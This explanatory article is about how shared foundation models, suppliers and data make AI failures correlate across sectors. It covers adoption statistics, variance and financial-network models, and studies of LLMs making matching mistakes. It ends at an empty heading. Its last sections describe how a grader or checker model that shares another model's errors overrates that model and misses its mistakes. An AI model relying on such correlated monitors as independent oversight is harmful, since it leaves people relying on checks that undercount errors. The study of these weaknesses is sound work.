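# Correlated deployment of AI across sectors and its systemic effects

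## How separate users of AI come to be linked

Correlated deployment of AI is the use of AI by different organisations whose outcomes move together because they share models, suppliers, data or information. The organisations may not know of one another, and what they share is often several contracts removed from them, inside products with different names and purposes. Economists and regulators care about this because errors that happen at the same time can make the worst days much worse, even if the average error rate is the same.

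Organisations that use AI for different tasks can be linked because their tools run on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that supports many applications. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that drafts doctors' notes from recorded consultations, a bank buys one that summarises loan applications, and an employer buys one that ranks job applicants. Three different firms sell the tools, but all three built them on the same model. If that model started dropping negations, so that "no history of" became "history of", the hospital's note would list an illness the patient never had, the bank's summary would list a default that never happened, and the employer's tool would mark down an applicant for a dismissal that never happened. AI could expose financial institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to European Central Bank research published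 in November 2026 and reported in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

### Down the supply chain

The hospital's staff see the application, which consists of a screen, standing instructions to the model, a connection to the hospital's records and perhaps extra training on medical text. The application's maker controls these parts, and a bug in them harms only that maker's customers.

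The hospital, the bank and the employer are linked through the foundation model that underlies their applications. Few companies can afford to build such a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review with contributions from more than 100 experts, estimates that a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and that costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Application makers therefore commonly rent access to another company's model. Their software sends text to the model over the internet and receives text back.

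The model runs in the data centres of a cloud provider. The three paths stay together there unless the developer offers its model through several clouds, in which case an outage at one may stop the hospital's tool but not the bank's. Other organisations can join the group at this level, since a school whose tutoring software uses a rival model may still depend on the same cloud. Cloud providers, in turn, buy specialised chips from a handful of firms. A chip shortage seldom stops a service that is already running, but it limits how quickly a customer can move to another one. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record a discussion of a small survey by members of the consortium, a forum the Bank runs with industry. The survey suggested that concentration arises particularly at the model and computing levels, where alternatives are few. Its organisers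 had polled their own professional contacts, which is weak evidence about a whole industry, though the result fits what is known about costs.

Training data can also link users, although it shapes the models before anyone in this chain buys them. Developers draw on much of the same public text, so the school's model and the hospital's model may have learned the same mistake. Outsiders can't easily establish how far the datasets overlap. Bengio and colleagues note that companies usually limit what they disclose about their datasets, partly for legitimate commercial and security reasons. Buyers also see little of the rest of the chain, so the hospital in the example would probably not know that it shares a model with the bank. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) show that in February 2026 the consortium's members discussed firms' limited view of model design,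 changes in performance and update schedules.

### Four links and two ways for trouble to travel

Four kinds of link can make the outcomes of separate adopters move together:

- They use the same model, so its errors and habits appear in all their products. This holds even without a common supplier, for instance when two firms download the same openly available model and run it on their own machines.
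- They depend on the same supplier, whose outage, price rise or withdrawal reaches all of them, even if it sells each of them a different model.
- Their models learned from the same training data and may have picked up the same gaps and falsehoods, whoever built them.
- They receive the same incoming information, such as a price feed, a news story or a false web page, and respond to it at about the same time.

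Banks reacted to the same headlines long before they used language models. AI strengthens this link when many systems interpret a headline in the same way and act within seconds, or when customers use AI too. At the consortium's June meeting, members raised the possibility that widespread use of AI tools could influence customer behaviour at scale, and one suggested that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf) might actively drive such behaviour.

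Failures can also reach many organisations in two ways, through a common shock or through contagion. A common shock is one event that hits many adopters directly and at once. The dropped negations are a common shock because they harm the hospital, the bank and the employer without any of them passing the failure to the others. Contagion is the spread of a failure from one organisation to others through trade, credit or data links. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the European body that monitors the stability of the financial system, gives an example in which an AI system that runs a power grid or telecom network fails and stops digital payments and trading platforms, causing a financial crisis. Such a crisis could affect banks that don't use AI.

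A faulty model that damages many companies at once may harm their lenders in two ways, through the lenders' own use of the model and through loans that the companies can no longer repay. The ECB research covers both routes, since it also includes banks' exposure to businesses that AI is changing.

Sources do not always distinguish contagion from a common shock. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) for October report that members illustrated "contagion risk" with firms that use the same AI models for coding support and end up with very similar programs. The firms in this example acquire the same weakness separately, without anything passing between them, and the danger is a common shock that exposes it in all of them.

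The same minutes distinguish two risks that people often conflate. Concentration risk comes from many adopters depending on the same supplier or component. If 200 clinics use one transcription company and its servers go down, all of them have to type their own notes. Correlation risk comes from separately supplied systems responding similarly or making similar mistakes. Two banks might buy different credit-scoring models from rival companies, yet both models could underrate the same group of borrowers because they were trained on the same decades of loan records. The minutes list dependence on a few critical vendors under one heading and the use of similar models "even across different vendors" under another. Cecchetti and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, linking a small number of providers to single points of failure and model uniformity to correlated exposures.

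A clinic that signs up a second transcription company removes much of its concentration risk, but a bank that buys a second credit score may get the same assessment of a borrower from both.

### The claim under test

Bengio and colleagues argue that a small number of models, most of them from the United States and China, underpin AI applications in health care, finance, education and other fields, and together affect billions of users. A fault in one of these models can therefore spread to every application that depends on it and cause failures in several sectors at once. They add that separately developed models may also share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways.

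The mechanism is hard to dispute, but the report offers little measurement of how much it matters. It gives the national origin of the "notable" models of 2024 (64.5% American, 24.2% Chinese). Those figures count the models built, and would be the same if every hospital used a different one. Estimating how many organisations a single fault could reach requires knowing the share of applications that run on each model.

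A fault in a model reaches an application only if the application uses the faulty version and requests the kind of output the fault affects. It then reaches a patient or a borrower only if nobody catches it. A doctor who rereads an AI-drafted note will strike out an invented illness, but an employer who never looks at applicants ranked below the top twenty will not notice that one was ranked too low. Sharing a model therefore exposes users to the same fault, which can be a nuisance in one sector and a serious harm in another.

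### How far adoption has gone

Exposure requires adoption, which official statistics measure. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 19.95% of enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Adoption varies widely between countries. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports 42% for Denmark, 37.8% for Finland and 5.2% for Romania. Newer national data suggest that the EU figure is out of date. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports that the 55% share was up 17 percentage points in a year, and that AI was used by 83% of enterprises with 100 or more employees and 96% of those in publishing and information technology services.

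The U.S. Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% at the start of November 2026, according to official results tabulated in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* by the consultancy Kent Applied. The share in health care and social assistance was 25.3%. In early May, when the national rate was 19.8%, the rate was 39.7% in information, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

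Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six successive Census surveys up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% in every size group below 50. In Europe, Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, found that small and medium-sized firms were behind large ones in every country she examined.

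Other surveys give far higher numbers, and the reasons bear on what the numbers can say about coupling. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, set three American surveys from the end of 2025 next to each other:

| What the survey counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI, each firm counting once | 18% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their work | 41% |
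| Workforce at firms that use large language models | 54% |
| Workforce at firms that use any AI | 78% |

Most of the gap probably comes from what each survey counts. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms and employ about 27% of the workforce, while those with 250 or more make up under 1% of firms and employ 56%. A survey that counts firms therefore counts mostly small ones. The results also depend on who answers, since executives may feel some pressure to report that they are using AI, and on how the question is worded. When the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI "in producing goods or services" in November 2025 and began asking about any business function, the rate in manufacturing rose by 159%. In October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau changed the question again to ask about "Super Intelligence". This seems to have had little effect so far,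 as the national rate was 24.6% in the last survey before the change and 24.2% in the next.

Figures weighted by employment are a better guide than counts of firms to how much work one fault could disturb. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms use AI, or 32% when weighted by employment, and that use reaches 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. A fault would therefore probably disturb the most work directly in a fairly small number of big organisations, which also have the most customers and suppliers to whom disruption could spread.

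None of these percentages measures dependence. A firm where one person drafts advertisements with a chatbot gives the same answer as a firm whose claims department would stop without AI. Surveys that measure depth of use show modest results. In an ECB study of about 6,000 firms, about 70% of euro area firms reported some use in 2025, but only 7% called it significant (Cyprus Mail, *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress*, 2026). In the Census working paper, 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that 69% of firms used AI and that the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

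These answers are from 2025 and early 2026, and dependence may have deepened since. In one sign that it was already deepening, the share of task-oriented conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, in which users handed a task over instead of working through it with the model rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, EconoTimes reports. Surveys can also miss dependence. The Census working paper found workers using AI at firms that had not formally adopted it, and a firm where nobody uses AI may still rely on a payroll company that does.

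The adoption figures also don't show which model or cloud each business uses, and this gap matters more here than the others. Two firms that both report using AI may share every layer of the supply chain or hardly any of it. At an adoption rate of 25%, a fault in a model used by 40% of the American businesses that use AI would directly affect about 10% of all American businesses. If the most widely used model had only a 5% share, a fault in it would directly affect little more than 1%.

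### What would count as evidence of coupling

The most direct test is whether failures coincide more often than they would by chance. Suppose the hospital's tool and the bank's tool each fail on 1% of days. If their failures are independent, both tools fail on the same day about once in 27 years (0.01 × 0.01, or one day in 10,000). If half of each tool's failures instead come from the model they share, each still fails on about 1% of days, but they fail together on about one day in 200. That is nearly twice a year, and about fifty times as often as if their failures were independent.

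Neither the hospital nor the bank could detect a link from its own records, which look the same with or without one. Someone has to combine the records and compare the joint rate with the product of the separate rates. A ratio close to one would be evidence against a link in practice, even if there were few suppliers.

A high ratio would not prove the claim, because failures can coincide for other reasons. A regional power cut stops tools that share no AI component, and a flu epidemic or a market panic can overload many systems in the same week. A fair test compares users of the same model with organisations in the same sectors, on the same days, that use a different model or none. Timing also helps, since a common shock should appear everywhere at once, while contagion should follow the links between organisations with some delay. Outages at shared suppliers, such as those of 3 September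 2026, suit these comparisons because they have a definite start. Wrong answers are harder to study because they may go unnoticed for months and because even models from different companies make some of the same mistakes. Researchers therefore have to give several systems the same cases and count how often they go wrong together.

Tracing these links requires a record of who depends on what. The ECB research called for better data on AI use. Until such data exist, investigators will often know how many organisations failed on a given day but not which of them failed for the same reason.

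## Independent adopters and a connected network compared

If investigators had such a record and knew how strongly the failures of any two adopters were correlated, they could work out how bad the worst days should be. They could start by reasoning like an insurer that covers many hospitals against errors by their AI tools. On any day some tools do worse than usual and others better. In a large group these differences nearly cancel, though how nearly depends on whether the tools fail independently.

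### What averaging leaves behind

Suppose N adopters each make an error with variance s², the average squared distance of the error from its mean. Let r be the correlation between any two adopters' errors, so r is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

The variance of a sum is the total of a square grid with one row and one column for each adopter. The N cells on the diagonal pair each adopter with itself and contain s². The other N(N − 1) cells pair different adopters and contain r s². Taking the average means dividing the sum by N, which divides its variance by N²:

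Variance of the average = [N s² + N(N − 1) r s²] / N² = (1 − r)s²/N + r s²

As N grows, (1 − r)s²/N shrinks towards zero, but r s² stays the same. This is because the grid's diagonal has only N cells, too few to matter after division by N², whereas the number of pairs grows about as fast as N² itself. We can also split each error into a part that all adopters share, with variance r s², and a private part with variance (1 − r)s². When the errors are averaged, the private parts offset one another and the shared part is unchanged.

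Ross, So and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to AI traders in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They split each trader's orders into a part that pushes the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder, and the formula describes the remainder. They find that the remainders of different language models are positively correlated, so the floor in their data is above zero.

The floor does not include constant errors. If every hospital's tool always understates pain in the same group of patients by the same amount, that bias adds nothing to s² or r, and averaging does not reduce it.

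A convenient way to express the loss of averaging is the effective number of independent adopters, meaning the number of truly independent adopters whose average would vary as much as that of the correlated group. Setting s² divided by this number equal to the variance above gives

Effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

With r = 0.1, ten adopters are equivalent to about 5 independent ones, a hundred to about 9 and a thousand to 9.9. The equivalent number never exceeds 1/r, which here is 10, however many adopters join. In the example of the hospital and the bank, where a shared model caused half of each tool's failures, the correlation was about 0.5. At that correlation, the failures of a million organisations would average out no better than those of two independent ones.

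Real adopters are correlated to different degrees, but if their variances are equal, the formula still holds with r as the average correlation over all pairs. Ross and colleagues use this to work out what a mixture of models achieves. They divide the variance of each agent's remainder into a part common to its model family, a part common to all agents and a part unique to that agent. If these make up 20%, 10% and 70%, and everyone uses one family, r is 0.3 and the effective number can't exceed 3.3. With ten equally popular families, the average r falls to 0.12 and the ceiling rises to 8.3. Adding more families raises the ceiling towards 10 but never past it, because the 10% common to all agents remains. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, the part common to all agents came mostly from the traders' circumstances. The traders all started with the same portfolio, ran into limits on cash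 or holdings at similar moments and reacted alike.

### A thousand firms

If 1,000 firms each have an AI failure on 1% of days, the expected number of failures is 10 a day, whatever the correlation between them. Correlation changes how the failures bunch together.

| Correlation between firms | Effective number of firms | Expected failures a day | Standard deviation | Expected square of the number failing |
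|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 3 | 110 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 10 | 10 | 209 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 32 | 1,099 |
| 1 (all share one model and fail only with it) | 1 | 10 | 99 | 10,000 |

If the firms fail independently, between 4 and 16 of them fail on nearly every day. If they all fail together, none fail on 99 days out of 100 and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day.

A correlation of 0.01 sounds negligible, and in any one pair of firms it would be almost impossible to detect. Both firms would fail on the same day about once in 14 years, where chance alone would give once in 27. Yet it more than triples the standard deviation of the daily total. Anyone looking for weak links should therefore count failures across a whole population and see whether the count swings more than it should, which takes months of data and not decades. (The comparison groups described earlier are still necessary.)

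If the shared model is more reliable than the separate ones and fails on 0.5% of days, expected failures halve, from 10 a day to 5. If harm is proportional to the number of firms failing, sharing the model also halves expected harm. If harm grows with the square of that number, the independent firms produce an expected harm of about 110 a day (the variance, 9.9, plus the square of the mean, 100), while the shared model produces 0.005 × 1,000², or 5,000. Expected harm is then about 45 times higher with the shared model, even though every firm is more reliable.

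The assumption that harm grows with the square of the number of failures is convenient, but it is not a measurement. The comparison depends on whether the thousandth failure on a given day does more damage than the first. If harm grows with the number of failures raised to some power, the shared model becomes the worse choice once that power exceeds about 1.15, well below the assumed 2. With the square, the shared model would match the independent firms only if it failed on about 0.011% of days, or once in 25 years. Even if the better model's failures were only partly correlated across firms, the firms using it would do worse than independent firms once the correlation exceeded about 0.016.

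In some sectors, there are good reasons to expect harm to grow more than proportionally with the number of simultaneous failures. A hospital whose records system stops can send ambulances to the next hospital, unless that one has stopped too. There are enough repair crews, temporary staff and emergency credit for ten firms but not for a thousand. Elsewhere harm may be close to proportional. If a thousand firms lose the tool that drafts their advertisements, each works more slowly that day but doesn't slow the others. Harm can also grow less than proportionally, because one repair to a shared model fixes everyone's problem, and a fault that a thousand firms notice at once is likely to get attention quickly. An official who had to open a case on every day with at least one failure would greatly prefer sharing, because the better shared model fails on one day in 200, while at least one independent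 firm fails practically every day.

The correlation r and the standard deviation together do not determine how many firms fail on the worst day. Two populations of 1,000 firms can both have 10 expected failures a day, a correlation of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 32. In one, a shared fault stops all 1,000 firms about once in 990 days, and on other days about nine fail for unrelated reasons. In the other, no firm fails on ten days out of eleven, and on the remaining day each firm has an 11% chance of failing, so about 109 do. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, its expected value is the same in both. But if the surrounding economy can cope with 200 failures and not with 1,000, only the first population is dangerous, so a planner needs to know how the failures are linked as well as how strongly.

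None of this gives an individual firm a reason to avoid the shared model, since adopting it halves the firm's own failures. Beale and colleagues studied the same tension among banks in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011). A bank lowers its own chance of failure by diversifying, but banks that diversify in similar ways come to hold similar assets. If a regulator gives extra weight to avoiding several failures at once, the safest arrangement for each bank differs from the safest one for the system.

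Suppose there are two banks and two assets that crash independently of each other. In a given year, each asset has a 2% chance of a severe crash, which ruins any bank with at least half its money in that asset, and an 8% chance of a moderate crash, which ruins a bank only if all its money is in assets that crash. If each bank holds a different asset, each fails with probability 10% and both fail with probability 1%. If both banks split their money equally between the two assets, they always fail in the same years, so the probability that each fails and the probability that both fail are the same, 4.6%. Splitting the money therefore cuts each bank's risk of failure by more than half but makes a double failure more than four times as likely.

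### Why a hub's troubles do not average out

So far the firms have been linked only by correlation. Firms also buy from one another, so a shock to one can spread to others even if the original shocks are independent. *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012) works out when such shocks can affect the economy as a whole. Economists had long assumed that they were too small to matter in total, because with n sectors their combined effect should shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

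Their simplest case is a star, an economy in which one sector, the hub, supplies all the others. Purchased inputs make up about 55% of production costs in their American data. With that share, a 1% fall in the hub's productivity lowers total output by at least 0.55%, whether there are ten sectors or ten thousand. Shocks to the other sectors average out, but a shock to the hub reaches every sector.

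Whether shocks average out depends on how unequal the sectors are as suppliers, not on how densely they are linked. Shocks average out at the usual rate in a ring, where each sector supplies only the next, and also when every sector supplies every other equally (provided that purchased inputs do not play too large a part in production). Indirect links also matter. Two economies can have the same number of large suppliers, with the same number of customers each, and still differ greatly in volatility because the large suppliers in one of them depend on a common supplier. In November 2008 the chief executive of Ford asked the US Senate to rescue his competitors, General Motors and Chrysler, because the three carmakers had many suppliers in common. He argued that the collapse of either rival would disrupt Ford's production within days, if not hours.

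Acemoglu and colleagues found that the American economy was closer to the star than to the ring, using official accounts of which industries bought from which between 1972 and 2002. For 1972, they compared a division of the economy into 84 sectors with one into 483. With ordinary averaging, the finer division would have reduced the effect of sectoral shocks by 58%, but the actual reduction was 29%. They then extrapolated to about 2,300 sectors, each with a standard deviation of 5.8% in its productivity. Ordinary averaging would leave the whole economy with a standard deviation of about 0.1%. The slower rate of averaging they inferred from the network gives about 1.8%, close to the roughly 2% seen in American GDP. They describe this calculation as merely suggestive, and it extrapolates a long way from a few hundred sectors, but the comparison of 84 and 483 sectors needs no extrapolation.

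Inequality between suppliers carries over to AI most easily, and so does the case of a common supplier two steps away, which for AI users may be the cloud behind several models. Other assumptions fit less well:

- The shocks to different sectors are independent. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a fault may strike several hubs at once and the result would understate the danger.
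- The network is fixed. A customer who can switch models in an afternoon weakens the hub, and one whose software works with only a single model does not.
- A shock makes the supplier less productive, so that its product becomes scarcer and dearer. A model that gives wrong answers at the usual price and speed is a different kind of trouble, because no price rise warns the customers.
- Buyers spend a fixed share of their costs on each input and can adjust how much of it they use.

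The assumption of fixed spending shares limits how well the result applies to AI, because it makes a supplier's weight in total output equal to its share of all sales in the economy. If an AI company accounted for 0.1% of all sales, even a 99% collapse in its productivity would reduce output by only about 0.5%. That may be reasonable over a year, when customers have time to rearrange their work. It is much less reasonable over a single morning when a claims department can't open its files, because the department can't replace the missing input that quickly. Similarly, a power cut costs a factory far more than the price of the electricity it didn't get. For a tool that staff can do without for a day, however, sales may overstate the loss. The star network therefore explains why a hub matters, but not how much a particular AI outage would cost. The theorems also deal with ordinary fluctuations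 around the average and leave extreme collapses to separate work.

### Why dense links help with small losses and hurt with large ones

Debts differ from supplies because a borrower either pays in full or defaults. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) studied banks that lend to one another and also owe money to outsiders, such as depositors, who must be paid first. When a bank can't repay the other banks in full, those banks receive less and may default too.

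Imagine ten equal banks. Each has $10 million to spare after paying its outside creditors, owes the other banks $120 million in total, and is owed the same amount by them. One of the banks then suffers a loss. The number that default depends on who has lent to whom:

| Pattern of lending | Defaults after a $55 million loss | Defaults after a $150 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank lends to every other | 1 | 10 |
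| A ring, in which each bank lends only to the next | 5 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, in which every bank lends to the rest of its group | 5 | 5 |

After the $55 million loss, the bank uses its own $10 million and is $45 million short. If it owes money to all nine others, each loses $5 million and can absorb it. In the ring, one creditor bears the whole shortfall, absorbs $10 million and passes on $35 million, and so on until four more banks have defaulted. The $150 million loss exceeds the $100 million that all ten banks can absorb together, and with dense lending every bank now loses more than it can absorb. The two separate groups do better because the losses don't reach the second group. Depositors and other outside creditors of the first group bear what its banks can't.

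The switch happens when the loss exceeds the spare money in the whole system, which is n(a − v) for n banks, each with income a and outside obligations v. If p banks suffer losses at once, the threshold for each loss is n(a − v)/p. In the example, the threshold falls from $100 million when one bank suffers a loss to $50 million when two do. If a fault in a shared AI model caused losses at all ten, the threshold would be $10 million, the amount each bank could absorb alone. A common shock removes the protection that dense lending offers, because no unharmed bank is left to share the loss.

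The result depends on several assumptions: the banks are the same size, their loans are unsecured and rank behind outside claims, they owe one another enough for trouble to spread, and a failing bank recovers almost nothing by selling its long-term projects early. The three economists relax some of these. If banks can recover part of a project's value by selling it piece by piece, dense lending goes from best to worst more gradually. Differences in bank size change the threshold but don't remove the effect. The economists leave out panic sales that lower the price of assets other banks hold, and lenders who refuse to renew short-term loans. Both could matter a great deal in a real crisis.

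Simulations by other researchers suggest that the trade-off does not depend on these tidy patterns. *Towards a Proper Assignment of Systemic Risk*, a 2013 study, found it in many kinds of networks. If even a small fraction of shocks came from a distribution with many extreme values, the best structure could change from well connected to isolated. In thinly linked networks, adding or moving a few links could disproportionately change the number of defaults. The study cites a real network with only 3% of the possible links, in which trouble starting at any bank could still reach 97% of the others.

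Lending is a poor analogy for the relationship between an AI supplier and its customers. Ten creditors who divide a loss each bear a tenth of it, but every customer of a faulty model gets the whole fault, however many customers there are. Dense links therefore don't absorb the harm when a model gives a wrong answer. They may absorb it in an outage, if customers can move to another provider. Rival providers with spare computing capacity could take on the customers of a small one that stopped, whereas the customers of the largest might overload all the rest. The theorem does not prove this, because the outage case is only analogous to lending. It applies more directly one step later, when firms harmed by an AI failure can't repay their banks, and the banks owe one another money.

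### Undiversifiable risk and risk to a whole system

The floor r s² and the spread of defaults are different dangers, although writers often call both "systemic". Undiversifiable risk is the risk that remains no matter how many adopters are averaged over. Risk to a whole system is the chance that the system stops doing its job, so that patients can't get treatment or payments don't go through. *Toward a framework for systemic multi-hazard and multi-risk assessment and management*, which deals with natural hazards, describes this second kind of risk as small changes within a system leading to its collapse, usually by contagion.

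Undiversifiable risk and a threat to the whole system can each occur without the other. If a shared model misspelled street names in every hospital's letters on the same morning, the errors would be perfectly correlated and adding more hospitals would not average them out, but patients would still be treated. In the ring of banks, a single loss at one bank, unrelated to anything elsewhere, brought down half the system. Whether an undiversifiable risk threatens the whole system also depends on how large the common loss is compared with what the system can absorb, and on whether it spreads further.

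Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve staff writing in a personal capacity, model both dangers for groups of AI agents in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. In their example of a common shock, each agent has independent losses that average 0.15, and a fault in the shared model adds a loss of 1 to every agent with probability 3%. The expected loss is 0.18 per agent. As the group grows, the average loss per agent over the worst 5% of cases, a standard measure of extreme risk, settles at 0.75. The fault accounts for three of those five percentage points, so it adds 0.6 to the ordinary 0.15. Without the fault, the worst-case average falls to 0.15 in a large group. Nagaraj and Lee call the 0.75 a systemic floor, but they prove only that it can't be diversified away. Whether a loss of that size endangers the financial system depends on how much capital is available to absorb it, which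 their theorem doesn't address.

Contagion is a separate case with its own threshold. Outbreaks stay small if each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average. If the average is two, a large outbreak reaches about 80% of the group. These results hold for a network in which agents are linked at random and compromise spreads across each link independently. A hub with many links would need a separate calculation.

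Nagaraj and Lee also show that a floor can arise among agents that have no model in common. They assume that agents imitate one another, and that an agent passes on 10% of its peers' average loss in normal times and 60% under stress. Losses then rise together in bad times, and the worst-case average is 0.29, compared with an expected loss of 0.17. An inventory of who uses which model would not reveal this effect. The effect disappears if agents do not imitate one another more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee assume that they do, and suggest testing this in experiments.

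They chose all these numbers to illustrate the structure of the problem rather than estimating them from data, and they describe calibration as the central open problem. Ross and colleagues measured correlations between real models, but in a simulated market with a single asset whose true value the researchers set. Neither paper supplies an r for a real population of hospitals, banks or employers. In the example of 1,000 firms, raising r from 0.01 to 0.1 makes expected harm about five times as large if harm grows with the square of the number of firms that fail, but does not change it if harm is proportional to that number.

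## Why models from different companies make the same mistakes

When two lenders buy credit models from rival companies, their errors are correlated if the models misjudge the same applicants. Researchers can study this in language models because some leaderboards that rank models by test score also publish every model's answer to every question. How often two models agree is a poor measure of shared errors, since two good models agree most of the time just by being right.

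### Counting shared mistakes

Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both miss about 40 questions. If they also guess evenly among the three wrong options, they choose the same wrong answer on about 13 of those 40. Two models with no link between them would therefore give the same answer to about 653 questions (640 right and 13 wrong).

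Now suppose that the models get 100 of the same questions wrong and give the same wrong answer on 60 of them. They fail together two and a half times as often as chance predicts, and when they do, their wrong answers match 60% of the time instead of 33%. A researcher can report the 60% alone or measure agreement across all 1,000 questions. The models' answers match on 760 questions (700 right and 60 wrong), compared with the 653 expected by chance. Dividing this excess by the largest possible excess gives (760 − 653) / (1,000 − 653), or 0.31. On this scale, 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree.

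Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, define a measure of the second kind, which they call CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

CAPA uses the probability that a language model gives to each option, not just the model's top choice. Two models that give an option 49% and 51% therefore don't count as completely disagreeing, even if their top choices differ. Observed agreement is the chance that two answers, one drawn at random from each model's probabilities, would be the same, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(m − 1), where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option and m is the number of options.

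The r in the earlier formulas depends only on how often both models fail, so it is a different measure from either of these numbers. In the example, r is about 0.38, and it would be the same if the models never chose the same wrong option.

These measures also require both models to face the same cases, as when two lenders assess one applicant, two forecasters are asked about the same election, or one model checks another's work. The hospital's and the bank's tools handle different cases, so they can fail together only through a weakness as general as the dropped negations, and test scores are little help in estimating how common such weaknesses are.

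### Several hundred models on the same questions

The largest comparison of wrong answers is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It covers 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by HuggingFace, a platform for sharing models. When both models in a pair were wrong on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third by chance. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Every pair on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm exceeded the chance rate.

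Some pairs of models made nearly identical mistakes. Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both missed, unsurprisingly, since Meta built them on related language models. But a Google model and one from the software company Writer matched on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, which made up about 22% of the test, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. Buying both models as a precaution against errors would have given a customer almost no extra protection.

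Kim and colleagues then used a regression to test which characteristics of a pair of models were associated with matching errors. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the rate of matching wrong answers, sharing a base architecture added 7.6, and both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added 5. Accuracy mattered far more on Helm. Two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions both missed. Sharing a company raised this rate by only 2 points, but it rose to about 74% if both models were one standard deviation more accurate. On that evidence, two highly accurate models from different companies make more similar errors than two average models from the same company.

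The third test was closer to a real decision. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand. They defined a model's error as its rating minus the human one. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. This probably overestimates shared error, because fit is partly a matter of opinion and any oddity in the human rating affects both models' errors.

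Goel and colleagues also found that similarity rises with capability. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. On two sets of hard questions, the more accurate groups had higher CAPA. Both studies took model answers from the same HuggingFace leaderboard, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data. The models in both studies are also much less capable than those now on sale. If the trend has continued, today's best models share even more errors, but neither dataset can show whether it has.

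### When one model grades another

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. A grader that shares the other model's mistakes marks them as correct. Suppose a grader would get 800 of 1,000 questions right and a weaker model gets 400 right, with 380 in common. Both miss 180 questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the grader accepts 108 wrong answers and rejects 20 right ones, and the weaker model scores 49% instead of 40%.

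On both leaderboards, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company or family. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong.

Goel and colleagues ran a more realistic test, in which nine models marked other models' written answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured similarity separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. One Qwen model, made by Alibaba, marked a much smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions, at 51% against 41%. The correlation between the marks a grader gave and its similarity to the models it marked averaged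 0.84 across the nine graders. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because a good model deserves high marks and also resembles a good grader. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for all nine graders.

Overlapping errors also make a second model less effective as a safety check. In the first example above, a checker that flagged every answer that differed from its own would miss 13 errors in 1,000 answers if the two models' errors were independent, and 60 if they overlapped as described. The check is still worth having because it catches 140 of the 200 errors, but anyone who assumed independence would underestimate the remaining errors by a factor of more than four.

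Differences between models can also be useful in training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels produced by small models. The larger models improved more on tasks where the small and large models had initially differed more. This relationship was weaker but still present after the researchers controlled for the gap in accuracy.

### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

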